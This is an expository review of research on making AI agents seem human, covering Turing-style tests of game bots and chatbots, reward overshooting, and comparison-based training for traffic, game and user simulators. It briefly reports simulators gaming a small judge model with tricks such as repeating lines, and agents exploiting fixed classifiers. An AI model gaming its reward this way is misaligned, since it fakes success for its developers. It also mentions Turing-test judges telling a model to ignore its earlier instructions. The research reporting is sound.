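In 2012, two bots shared the $7,000 first prize with humanness ratings of 52%, according to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012). The human players averaged 40%. The third-placed bot scored 36%, closer to the human average than either winner.

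The winners used human behaviour in different ways. UT², from the University of Texas, replayed stretches of recorded human movement to explore the map and to free itself when it got stuck. *MirrorBot* describes a bot that copied the behaviour of the players it met, and argues that this made it seem more human.

Developers also wrote rules to catch behaviour that gives a bot away. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, give the examples of moving in circles, colliding with things, standing still and falling off the map. People occasionally do all of these, so a bot that never did them would be less like people in that respect, even if judges found it more convincing.

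Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) warn in *Navigates Like Me* that judging during play becomes another part of the game, with some players concentrating on winning and others on judging. Careless tagging would make the ratings less reliable, but it would also tend to bring the bots' and people's ratings closer together, so it doesn't readily explain why the bots came out 12 points ahead.

### Judging movement on video

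Devlin and colleagues avoided the distraction by showing judges videos. In their simpler task, a character had to run to one of 16 places on the map of a modern action game. Seven people supplied the recordings of human play, and the others came from two agents trained by reinforcement learning to reach the goal quickly. The "symbolic" agent received a short list of numbers, such as its position and the direction of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were.

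Sixty judges each watched ten pairs of videos. Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and four showed the hybrid agent and the symbolic agent. Judges picked out the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one. Both agents were good at the task, so skill alone didn't make them look human.

The judgements don't fit neatly on a single scale of human-likeness. When judges compared the two agents with each other, they found the hybrid agent more human-like than the symbolic one, by 78% to 22% in one group of judges and 62% to 38% in the other. But judges also found the hybrid agent easier to tell from a person, with a rate of 84% against 77% for the symbolic agent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, those two rates imply that judges should prefer the hybrid agent to the symbolic one only 39% of the time.

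Chance may explain part of this conflict, because different judges assessed each agent and the difference between 84% and 77% was barely statistically significant. The gap between 78% and 62% was clearer. Devlin and colleagues suggest that judgements may depend on which other videos a judge has seen.

The researchers also tried to automate the judging. They trained six kinds of classifier to separate recordings of people from recordings of agents, then compared the results with the judges' choices. The two best classifiers, which received only the character's position, identified 85% of new recordings correctly. But when both recordings in a pair came from agents, none of the six matched the judges' choices well.

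That weakness matters because a developer trying to improve an agent needs to know which of two agents is more human-like. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers as a reward because agents can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. Adversarial imitation reduces this problem by retraining its discriminator.

### An agent that passed without copying anyone

For the same game, Milani and colleagues built an agent that judges couldn't tell from people. They trained it with reinforcement learning, without training on human play. They had watched the earlier agents and noted three faults: sudden turns, frequent collisions with walls and unexpectedly slow movement. They took the hybrid agent's reward, which included 1 point for reaching the goal, and added penalties for these faults, such as 0.05 points for hitting a wall. They also let the agent make smaller turns, so it could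 move more smoothly.

The researchers recruited 192 judges online and showed each of them six pairs of videos, with a person in one video and an agent in the other. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Study | Agent | Judges | Judgements | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | Symbolic | 30 | 180 | 77% (mean) |
| Devlin and colleagues | Hybrid | 30 | 180 | 84% (mean) |
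| Milani and colleagues | Symbolic | 50 | 300 | 83% (median) |
| Milani and colleagues | Hybrid | 50 | 300 | 83% (median) |
| Milani and colleagues | With added penalties | 92 | 552 | 50% (median) |

The result for the new agent is less precise than 552 judgements might suggest, because all 92 judges watched the same six pairs. The median is also coarse, because each judge gave only six answers. If judges could pick out the person 55% of the time, the median judge would usually still get three out of six right. But the drop from 83% to 50% is too large for this to explain.

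The agent's success shows that fooling judges is a different goal from matching human behaviour. Its reward contained no information about how often people hit walls, where they hesitate or which routes they prefer. The penalty for hitting walls pushes collisions towards zero, whatever the human rate is. The researchers shaped the agent using their own sense of what looked artificial, and the judges evidently shared enough of that sense for the agent to pass.

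Judges most often explained their choices by citing smooth movement, apparent purpose and attention to the surroundings, but they disagreed about what these signs meant. Judges who were right more than 80% of the time more often described human movement as smooth, while less accurate judges more often took smoothness as a sign of a machine. Many judges took collisions as a sign of a machine, but one thought a brief bump into a wall showed that a distracted person was playing.

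They also interpreted the question differently. Milani and colleagues asked which character moved more like a person would in the real world. In a sample of 53 explanations, only two were clearly about real-world movement, while 11 were about how people control game characters. Running sideways to dodge fire, for example, is normal for a player but odd for a pedestrian. Developers who want artificial players to test a new game need them to behave like players, but those who want a believable crowd may prefer characters that behave like pedestrians.

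### Machines that seem more human than people

Conversational tests give the clearest evidence that a machine can seem more human than people do. In Jones and Bergen's study of 1,023 five-minute games, judges picked GPT-4.5, playing an introvert who used slang, over the real person 73% of the time. The rate was 69% among psychology students and 76% among people recruited online.

A second experiment, with 396 games of 15 minutes each, used the same persona with two models. Judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. Only GPT-5's result was statistically distinguishable from 50%, and only barely. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 17% of the time, so they weren't merely guessing.

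Judges most often justified their verdicts by the style of the language (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were most accurate when they relied on how directly someone answered questions, or on the person not knowing something an AI could have answered. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because language models are trained on so much text about both.

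Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen point out that a speaker can also be judged human by failing to fit the judge's idea of a machine. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the language models were judged human because they made mistakes like a person would. However, they needed instructions to do so.

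Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested whether judges could tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a person in Finnish. They expected the model to do worse than models had done in English, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. Thirty-six judges questioned a person and the model and gave 178 verdicts on individual answers. Each judge then gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

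Judges said they had relied on colloquial language in 23 of their verdicts on individual answers, and they always took it as a sign of a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In most of these exchanges, the answer the judge found more colloquial was the model's, so colloquial language was better evidence of the model than of a person. The model was following a prompt it had written itself, which called for everyday expressions, incomplete sentences and occasional inconsistency.

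### Why a target of seeming human can be overshot

Suppose people use slang in 30% of their messages, and a judge believes slang is a sign of a human. She compares one message from a person with one from a model. If only one contains slang, she picks that one as the person's, and otherwise she guesses. The table shows what happens as the model uses more slang. The log loss is the average for predicting whether a person's message contains slang.

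| Model's messages with slang | Model chosen as human | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.76 |
| 30% (same as people) | 50% | 0.61 |
| 60% | 65% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.64 |

A developer who trains the model to win will keep increasing its use of slang, because the win rate keeps rising as slang use passes the level seen in people. Log loss is lowest when the model uses slang exactly as often as people do. A model trained on log loss can still exaggerate human habits, but this increases the loss.

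One remedy would be to aim for a win rate of 50% instead of the highest possible rate. That would work in this example because slang is the only cue. With several cues, a model can reach 50% by making errors that cancel out. The verdicts on individual answers in the Finnish experiment were close to an even split, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided, but the balance depended on what judges relied on:

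| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Right minus wrong, as a share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 58 | −35% |
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes | 73 | +14% |
| Known abilities and weaknesses of language models | 24 | +29% |

The remaining 23 verdicts relied on other evidence and barely changed the total. Judges could therefore detect some differences between the model and people, but their mistakes about language hid this in the overall result, so an even split doesn't show that a model behaves as people do.

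In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) trained language models to score higher on a fixed measure of human-likeness. They had GPT-5 suggest what distinguished the people from the machines in 557 of Jones and Bergen's games. After reducing its suggestions to 16 traits, such as brief replies, lowercase typing and small typos, they weighted each trait using the speakers' known identities. They then generated conversations, scored them and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

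In one test, 69 people played a doctor and talked to two chatbots playing patients. The trained version of a 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% in these comparisons, the untrained version 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. No real person played a patient, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model was more convincing than people.

Training also made the model less varied on several traits, including how brief its replies were and how directly it answered questions about itself. Its variety increased on some other traits, and Hasan and colleagues say these observations aren't conclusive. A fixed reward is likely to reduce variety somewhat, because it favours brief replies every time, whereas real patients sometimes ramble.

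Overshooting may be harmless in an invented game character, which doesn't have to match a real population. But players disagree about what is convincing, so no single character will suit them all. Milani and colleagues suggest offering characters that fit different players' beliefs, such as ones that move more smoothly for players who think smooth movement looks human.

### Whether better judges would solve the problem

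Most of these judges were ordinary people who had little time and got no feedback on their answers. Experts, or people given more time and feedback, might not be fooled. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) ran a three-player test with no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the person. They argue that earlier claims of models passing the test were premature.

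Longer exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the Finnish games had no time limit either and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4, an older model, and even in five-minute games judges chose the related GPT-4o only 21% of the time when it had no persona. Extra time may still help judges a little. Among people recruited online, LLaMa's win rate was 65% in five-minute games and 56% in 15-minute games, though that difference could be due to chance.

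In Jones and Bergen's study, judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at identifying people. Familiarity with video games didn't help the judges in Milani and colleagues' study either. Milani and colleagues suspect it would matter more for judging a full game than for judging movement alone, since everyone has seen people walk and run.

Knowing the group the model is imitating seems more useful. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model handled the slang and facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Shared knowledge may also explain why students in Jones and Bergen's study did better than people recruited online, since they could ask each other about campus life. The students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students most of the time.

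Interaction lets judges create situations that a model handles badly. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its earlier instructions. Few judges tried either tactic, and those who did may have been more skilled anyway. In games, Milani and colleagues suggest blocking a character's path to see how it reacts, which judges can't do with a recorded video.

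Taking a majority vote among judges can also help. In Devlin and colleagues' study, individual judges were correct about four times out of five when a pair included a person, while the majority was correct on every such pair. But if most judges share a false belief, such as that machines don't write colloquially, voting makes the error more consistent.

Chatbots aren't reliably better judges than people. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. But on the transcripts that Hasan and colleagues used, GPT-5 identified the person 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the people who had held the conversations.

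A formula based on GPT-5's ratings of 32 traits did better still. It classified 77% of the conversations correctly, even though it scored each one separately and couldn't compare a person with a machine. The transcripts therefore contained differences that the human judges had missed. Hasan and colleagues fitted the formula's weights to conversations already labelled as human or machine, so its advantage over the judges came from recordings of people.

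## What human comparisons add when used for training

Judges who often mistake machines for people could still be useful in training, because a reward model combines many judgements and a policy's worst faults are easy to see. Several teams have trained human-like systems on comparisons, although in most cases a program made the comparisons rather than a person.

### Gross errors in simulated traffic

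In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving, and simulated each one five times with a traffic model called CTG. Human annotators picked the most realistic of the five simulations, which then counted as better than the other four. If they said that none looked realistic, the recorded scene counted as better than all five.

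A reward model learned from these choices. CTG was then trained further to score higher on that model while keeping its original training objective, a method the paper calls TrafficRLHF.

A developer can steer CTG towards a goal as it generates traffic, and Cao and colleagues tested it with five goals. In the table, "failures" is the share of road users that collided or left the road. "Deviation" measures how much the simulated patterns of acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) differed from the recorded ones.

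| Steered towards | Failures before | Failures after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| Staying on the road | 0.455 | 0.214 | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| A target speed | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.855 | 0.732 |
| Keeping to a speed limit | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.359 | 0.361 |
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.387 | 0.341 | 0.564 | 0.734 |

Failures fell most sharply in the first row, which used the same steering as the simulations the annotators had judged.

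A program counted these failures, so the same program could have supplied a training reward without any annotators. Cao and colleagues didn't try that, so their results can't show how much the human choices added. Steering road users away from collisions also relies on a rule, and 27% of them still failed, but that rule doesn't address leaving the road, and steering leaves the underlying model unchanged. Training the model on a rule against both collisions and leaving the road might have worked much better.

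The fall in deviation is better evidence that the annotators taught the model something about ordinary driving. Some of the fall could be a side effect of fewer near-crashes, since a simulated car may brake or swerve hard when it is steered away from a crash. But deviation also fell when the goal was a target speed, and failures hardly changed in that case.

Fewer failures don't always mean more realistic traffic. When waypoints guided the simulated traffic, failures such as crashes fell slightly, but acceleration deviated 30% more from that of real traffic. Cao and colleagues suggest that the guidance overpowered what the model had learned from the reward.

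Cao and colleagues did not ask people to judge the final simulations. Their only measure of human preference after training was the reward model's score, which the training was designed to raise. When annotators rejected all five simulations, the recorded scene counted as the preferred one, so some of the comparisons also contained demonstrations. They don't report how often this happened.

Human judgement should be more useful where nobody can write a rule to detect the fault. This is probably true of animated movement, since a walk can look wrong without any collision or fall. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) trains a reward model on people's pairwise judgements of animated movement and uses it to improve a motion generator. However, the reward is for movement that looks good to viewers, which is a different goal from matching how often people move in each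 way.

### Feedback on a model's own rollouts

Judging simulated traffic by eye is slow. Tian and Goel had five people rank 500 pairs of simulations by realism. A pair with one road user took 0.7 seconds on average, and a pair with 80 took 42 seconds. They estimate that one person would have needed about 633 days to rank the simulations in their main experiment.

They used a program instead. Their million-parameter model had already learned from Waymo's recordings by cloning. It produced 64 rollouts for each training scene, and the program ranked them by their distance from the recording. The 16 closest became the winners and the 16 farthest the losers in 16 comparisons. Further training made the winners more probable and the losers less probable.

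To calculate the distance, the program describes each road user at each moment by five features: collisions (weight 10), distance to the road edge (5), clearance from other road users (2), speed (1) and control effort (1), which is roughly how hard the road user is accelerating or braking. The program then pairs simulated moments with recorded ones to make the total difference as small as possible, a calculation called *optimal transport*, and adds up the results for all road users.

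Suppose a recorded car's speeds at four moments are 6, 3, 6 and 6 metres per second, and a simulated car's are 6, 6, 3 and 6. They differ at two of the four moments. Optimal transport pairs the two 3s, so the measured difference is zero, and a simulated driver is not penalised for slowing down slightly later than the recorded one.

Tian and Goel compared this ranking with several alternatives, using Waymo's realism score:

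| Training after cloning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.721 |
| Rollouts ranked by distance in position | 0.714 |
| Recording ranked above every rollout | 0.720 |
| Cloning the best-ranked rollouts | 0.723 |
| Rollouts ranked by collisions only | 0.724 |
| Rollouts ranked by all five features | 0.739 |

In theory, pairs that compare a recording with one of the model's own rollouts can specify the human distribution, but they didn't help here. Tian and Goel explain that cloning had already made the recordings much more probable than the rollouts. Training on these pairs widened that gap and barely changed which rollouts the model favoured. After this training, the model assigned the higher probability to the better of two rollouts 52% of the time, compared with 84% after training on ranked rollouts. The theory assumes an ideal network and a well-chosen penalty, so this result is evidence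 about one practical version of the method.

A model trained on the pairs can also learn a superficial difference instead of human-likeness. When Tian and Goel trained a classifier to separate recordings from rollouts, it was right 83% of the time but relied heavily on smoothness. Given two rollouts, it ranked a smooth one in which cars were stuck on the road above a jerky one with more human-like driving. Recorded driving is mostly smooth, but the model's rollouts don't have to obey vehicle physics, so smoothness is an easy way to tell them apart.

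Cloning the best rollouts helped little, apparently because it also made the worst ones more likely. Comparisons have the advantage of directly marking one behaviour as something to avoid, which demonstrations can't do. They have this advantage whether or not a human makes them.

Most of the improvement was again in avoiding gross errors. The realism score for staying on the road rose from 0.815 to 0.867, while the score for speed and acceleration fell slightly, from 0.417 to 0.415. Ranking by collisions alone wasn't enough, since it produced only a sixth of the total gain, but a broader set of rules might be. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* automatically labels a simulator's rollouts according to whether the movements are safe, follow traffic rules and are physically possible for the vehicle.

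There are two further reasons for caution about how much the rankings add. The five features also count toward the realism score, so the model was trained partly on the measure used to test it. And a 102-million-parameter version of SMART, trained only by imitation, scored 0.761 in the same comparison. Tian and Goel attribute the gap to their model's small size and expect larger models to benefit too. With less data, only half a comparison per scene, the model did worse.

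Cao and colleagues provide some evidence that judgements of a model's own behaviour are more useful than judgements of another model's. When they used the reward model trained on CTG's simulations to improve a different traffic model, TrafficGen, its failures fell from 0.39 to 0.22. When annotators judged TrafficGen's own simulations instead, failures fell to 0.18. Failures for a third model, BITS, fell from 0.314 to 0.23 with judgements of CTG and to 0.21 with judgements of its own simulations. The differences between the two sources of judgements are small, and changing the design of the reward network helped TrafficGen more, lowering its failures to 0.12.

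Tian and Goel's method uses recordings as the standard for human behaviour and ranks the model's existing behaviours to select those that come closest. Comparisons aren't the only way to give a model feedback on its own rollouts, since CAT-K corrects them using recordings without any ranking.

### Choosing one behaviour among several

A game designer may want a character to do one particular thing that players do. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies this in Bleeding Edge, an online team game. At the start of a match, players run for about ten seconds across an island to one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the main map.

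The agent was first trained to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It used all three pads in proportions similar to the players', with a bias towards the middle one, but reached a pad in only 56% of attempts. It was then trained to imitate 300 selected runs, 100 to each pad. After that, it reached a pad in 89% of attempts and divided its runs more evenly among the three, as the selected runs did. A designer can therefore shift a character's habits just by choosing which demonstrations to train it on.

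The last stage used comparisons to make the agent always go to the same pad. A program generated the comparisons by ranking runs to the chosen pad above runs to any other pad, and runs to any pad above runs that reached none. When two runs had the same kind of destination, it ranked the faster one higher. After further training on a reward model fitted to these comparisons, the agent went to the left pad nearly 100% of the time.

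These comparisons selected one human behaviour and eliminated the others, as Jelley and colleagues wanted, rather than teaching the agent to play like a person. The final agent is a worse copy of the players than the one before it, because no player population goes left every time. But it is better as a character with an assigned role, and it no longer gets lost on the way.

After training on only about 100 comparisons, the reward model matched the rule on more than 90% of new pairs. This efficiency depended on the earlier demonstrations, because the reward model reused the network that had learned from them to imitate players. Reward models given random summaries of the images instead were less accurate at every number of comparisons tested.

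The demonstrations also limited which behaviours the comparisons could select. Training towards the right pad stalled at a success rate of about 40%. The agent sometimes started on the right-hand side of the island, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad had begun there. From those starting points it almost never tried the behaviour that would have earned a reward. Jelley and colleagues solved the problem by cloning the 20% of the agent's own runs that the reward model scored highest, then resuming reinforcement learning.

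### Traits that separate people from chatbots

HAL, Hasan and colleagues' method for making chatbots seem more human, scores a conversation by a weighted sum of 16 traits. The weights are based on whether each speaker in transcripts of Turing-test games was actually a human or a machine, not on the judges' votes.

Brief, casual replies have the largest positive weight, at 1.37, followed by small typos and uneven punctuation at 0.71. GPT-5 had proposed natural, idiomatic phrasing, natural follow-up questions and slang as signs of a human speaker, but their weights are negative (−0.73, −0.43 and −0.22), so they point towards a machine once the other traits are taken into account.

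The chatbots in those games may have overdone these traits, since some were instructed to use slang, but a formula's weights can be hard to interpret when its traits overlap. If they did, the score describes how those people differed from those chatbots. It would then correct for particular models' faults, like the reward in the chess example that compares human frequencies with a model's. Applied to a chatbot that rarely uses slang, it would discourage slang even further.

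To train new models, Hasan and colleagues invented 1,800 patients and had eight language models write both sides of seven conversations between each patient and a doctor. They paired conversations that involved the same patient but had clearly different scores, which produced 7,175 comparisons.

The writers' average scores ranged from −2.69 for Llama-3.1-405B to −5.38 for GPT-4.1, so Llama's conversations probably won more than their share of comparisons. The trained models may have partly learned to write less like GPT-4.1 and more like Llama.

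The score partly carries over to conversations outside the original games. In a separate set of medical conversations, those in which a person played the patient scored about three points higher than those with GPT-3.5. However, one of the 16 traits, the use of emojis, never appeared in the medical conversations used for training.

HAL used labelled recordings to learn some real differences between people and machines, and taught those differences to chatbots. It then used the comparisons to select the most human-like model-written conversations.

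### Comparing each reply with the real one

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, included a real person's reply in every comparison. Their user simulator, an 8-billion-parameter model, first learned by cloning users' replies. Then, for each message, it wrote four possible replies. A much larger language model read the user's earlier messages and compared each of the four with the user's real reply. It gave a score of 1 if the real reply seemed much more likely to be the user's, 4 if the two seemed equally likely, and 7 if the simulator's reply seemed much more likely.

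In early experiments, simulators learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones. Wang and colleagues responded by capping the reward at a score of 5. The cap limits exaggeration, but it doesn't make a tie with the real reply the target, because a reply that scores 5 still gets a higher reward than one that scores 4.

They then asked 360 people to pick out the real user's reply from each pair. The table shows how often people chose the simulator's reply instead.

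| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 49% | 41% |
| Cloning, then reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Cloning, then reward for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, the new reward raised the simulator's score from 41% to 50%, which is what a perfect imitator would score. A reward for covering the same content as the real reply did equally well, so asking the judge which reply was the user's had no clear advantage there.

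The result for chatbot conversations is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues count the rise from 49% to 57% as an improvement, but the 49% from cloning alone was already the score expected of a perfect imitator. The simulator may have become more convincing than real users.

Other measurements suggest that the simulator trained to pass as the user also became more accurate. A different language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was usually better than the human judges at finding the real reply, but it too had the most difficulty with this simulator. The simulator's replies were also closer in content to the real ones than the cloned version's were, although the training didn't directly reward this. The human judges may have missed faults in the cloned version that the extra training removed.

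None of these tests measured whether the replies vary as much as real users' replies do. The judge stays the same throughout training, unlike a discriminator, so the simulator could settle on one convincing kind of reply for each situation.

These results look inconsistent with those of Gandhi and colleagues, whose models did very badly after training on a judge's scores for similar content. That kind of reward can't fully explain the poor results, because Wang and colleagues also tried one and it did no harm.

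The starting model and the judge probably mattered more. Wang and colleagues began with a cloned simulator and used a judge with 397 billion parameters, while Gandhi and colleagues began with an ordinary assistant and used a judge with 3 billion. Gandhi and colleagues' models learned to repeat earlier lines and to offer several alternative replies in brackets. These tricks worked less well when the judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. Wang and colleagues also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real ones. Gandhi and colleagues tried a length-based reward, but it led to other tricks.

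This is the best evidence among the cases here that comparisons can improve a model that has already learned from demonstrations. The judge contributed some knowledge of how to recognise a particular person's writing, and the recorded replies provided examples of that person's writing.

### Equal budgets of demonstrations and comparisons

Most of these experiments use human comparisons to further train a model that has already learned from demonstrations. They don't show whether putting the same effort into collecting more demonstrations would have improved the model as much.

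Each comparison can provide only a little information. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out that a pairwise question can provide at most one bit. The annotators who watched five traffic simulations had six possible answers, including "none", so each answer provided at most 2.6 bits. By contrast, the small version of Maia-3 has a log loss of 1.39, so each recorded chess move contains about two bits that the model couldn't predict. Some of that is chance, but a single game has dozens of moves, and nobody has to be paid to supply them.

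The number of bits in training data is only a rough guide to its usefulness. A human comparison can address the exact fault a developer wants to fix, while most recorded driving shows behavior the model already predicts well.

The closest to a direct test is *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), which tried to match the behaviour an individual user had demonstrated. Its method, DITTO, used four demonstrations. Training on 500 comparisons between an ordinary model's outputs did not improve on DITTO, because a judge could only choose between those outputs and they were too unlike the demonstrations. Even when the model had learned from the demonstrations before producing the pairs, it needed more than 500 comparisons to match DITTO.

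This is strong evidence that comparisons are a slow way to describe one person's behaviour, but it's based on the number of examples, not the time spent producing them. Writing a demonstration can take much longer than choosing between two answers. If a demonstration took half an hour and a comparison one minute, four demonstrations would take as long as 120 comparisons. The test also concerns only one person's behaviour, so it doesn't settle how the two kinds of data compare for matching a population.

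For simulated traffic, no study here compares the result of a fixed number of annotator hours with that of spending the same money on more recordings. None compares human choices with a rule-based reward on the same model, which would show what annotators recognize that a collision count doesn't measure.

A fair test would be easy to run on the jump-pad task. Jelley and colleagues estimate that 100 human comparisons would take less than an hour. In that hour, a designer could instead record about 300 ten-second runs to the left pad, with some time between them. Cloning those runs might be enough to make the agent choose the left pad, but it might not stop the agent from getting lost, since the agent cloned from 300 successful runs still failed to reach any pad 11% of the time. Reinforcement learning gave that agent 9,600 practice runs in which to correct such mistakes, and a reward for reaching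 the left pad could have corrected them without any comparisons.

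## Where recordings are unnecessary or insufficient

Training simulated drivers by self-play shows how far human-like behaviour depends on demonstrations. A simulator can reward a policy for reaching a destination without crashing, and copies of the policy learn by trial and error to share the road.

### Drivers trained without demonstrations

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues gave each simulated driver 1 point for reaching its destination and took away 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. After about a day of training on one graphics processor, the drivers reached 99.8% of their destinations in 10,000 new scenes, and fewer than 0.8% collided or left the road. The two best imitators of 2024 had collisions in 5% to 6% of scenes.

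The researchers did not measure realism, and a driver can avoid crashes without driving like a person. They also took starting points and destinations from Waymo's recordings. Each destination was where a real driver was at the end of a nine-second recording, so it revealed a lot about what that driver meant to do.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* measures the realism of policies trained in much the same way. Pure self-play scored 0.680, against 0.755 for a SMART model trained on all of Waymo's recordings. The self-play cars arrived too quickly, in 3.8 seconds on average, because reinforcement learning usually treats a later reward as worth less than an earlier one, so the policy learned to arrive as soon as it could. The cars roughly followed the human drivers' paths but were far from where the humans had been at each moment, with an average error of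 13.3 metres along the road and 2.4 metres across it.

The researchers then added a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of recorded driving. The average journey lengthened to 6.4 seconds, the error along the road fell to 5.6 metres, and realism rose to 0.725. When driving among replayed human drivers, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, down from 2.1%. Using up to 30 hours of recordings did not improve realism further.

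*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) did without recorded starts and destinations as well. It took only maps from real data and placed road users on them at random. The table shows its results for vehicles on a set of Waymo's validation scenes, using the 2024 version of the realism score. SPACeR is an earlier self-play method that penalises departures from a model trained on recordings. "Distance" is the average gap between the recorded path and the closest rollout.

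| Method | Recorded driving used in training | Realism | Collisions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | All of it | 0.766 | 6.0% | 1.5 m |
| SPACeR | Through the reference model | 0.741 | 3.6% | 4.1 m |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.6% | 6.1 m |
| Self-play with a simple reward | Starts and destinations | 0.710 | 3.8% | 12.7 m |

TerraZero's realism score was 0.026 below CAT-K's, and more than half of the gap came from speed and acceleration. TerraZero scored slightly higher on interactions with other road users, but that part of the score includes collisions, and the score tends to favour drivers without unpredictable lapses. For pedestrians and cyclists, TerraZero was further behind SPACeR, at 0.688 against 0.729.

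Human knowledge still entered TerraZero's training through its designers. They rewarded smooth driving in the middle of the correct lane and wrote rules for jaywalkers and for cautious and assertive drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports that Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, needed nine separately tuned reward terms. A developer who adjusts rewards until the traffic looks natural is acting as a judge, even without collecting formal comparisons.

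### Moving a driver to a new city

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from recordings made in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore through self-play on maps of the city, with local speed limits and traffic density. A penalty kept the adapted policy close to the Boston one.

| Policy tested in Singapore | Destinations reached | Realism |
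|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Boston | 42% | 0.680 |
| Cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| Cloned in Boston, then self-play on Singapore maps | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded Singapore driving, converted to the simulator's actions | 88% | 0.806 |

The ranges cover versions saved at different points in training, and the versions that reached more destinations were slightly less realistic. Adding Singapore demonstrations to the full procedure improved the results only a little more. A policy trained from scratch by self-play on the Singapore maps reached nearly every destination but was less realistic than the adapted policy, especially in speed and acceleration.

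Recordings of driving in Singapore were therefore mostly unnecessary, but recordings from Boston still helped. The map supplied what was specific to Singapore's roads, and the Boston recordings supplied general habits such as how sharply people brake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map can't easily convey local driving culture.

### Why self-play can't tell which convention people follow

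Driving on the left or the right is a convention, but self-play can learn it from a map that shows each lane's direction. A TerraZero policy trained only on US maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where people drive on the left. A policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748.

Suppose instead that two drivers meet on a track with no markings. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's:

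| | Second keeps left | Second keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps left | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| First keeps right | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

If the other driver keeps right with probability p, keeping right earns 2p − 1 on average and keeping left earns 1 − 2p. Suppose an untrained policy keeps right 52% of the time. Keeping right then earns 0.04 and keeping left earns −0.04, so training makes keeping right a little more likely. The other driver is a copy of the same policy, so p rises too, and the advantage of keeping right grows until both always keep right. A run that starts at 48% ends with both always keeping left.

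Two drivers earn the maximum reward if both keep left or both keep right, and neither can do better by switching sides alone. Game theorists call such an outcome an *equilibrium*, and this game has two equally good ones. More training can't show which one people use. If everyone in the area keeps left, a policy that learned to keep right will crash every time it meets a human driver.

A small amount of human data can determine which convention the copies learn. When they keep left and right equally often, both choices have an average reward of zero, so even a weak penalty for departing from a human policy that keeps left is enough to push training towards keeping left. This may be part of the reason that 30 minutes of driving had such a large effect. But picking the right convention is easier than matching a distribution. If people give way at a narrow gap 70% of the time, a penalty that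 only breaks ties won't teach the policy to give way at that rate.

### Diplomacy and Hanabi

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at once, and one player's unit can support another player's attack only if its order names that exact attack. In the version that researchers usually study, players can't talk, so allies must guess each other's intentions from their moves.

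In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, with a luck-adjusted average score of 78%. In that version one side's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium policy won't lose on average, whatever convention its opponent follows.

In the seven-player game, DORA did well only among copies of itself. The researchers tested it against SearchBot, an agent built from human games, by having one copy of one agent play against six copies of the other. If the two agents were equally good, the lone copy would score 14.3%.

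| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

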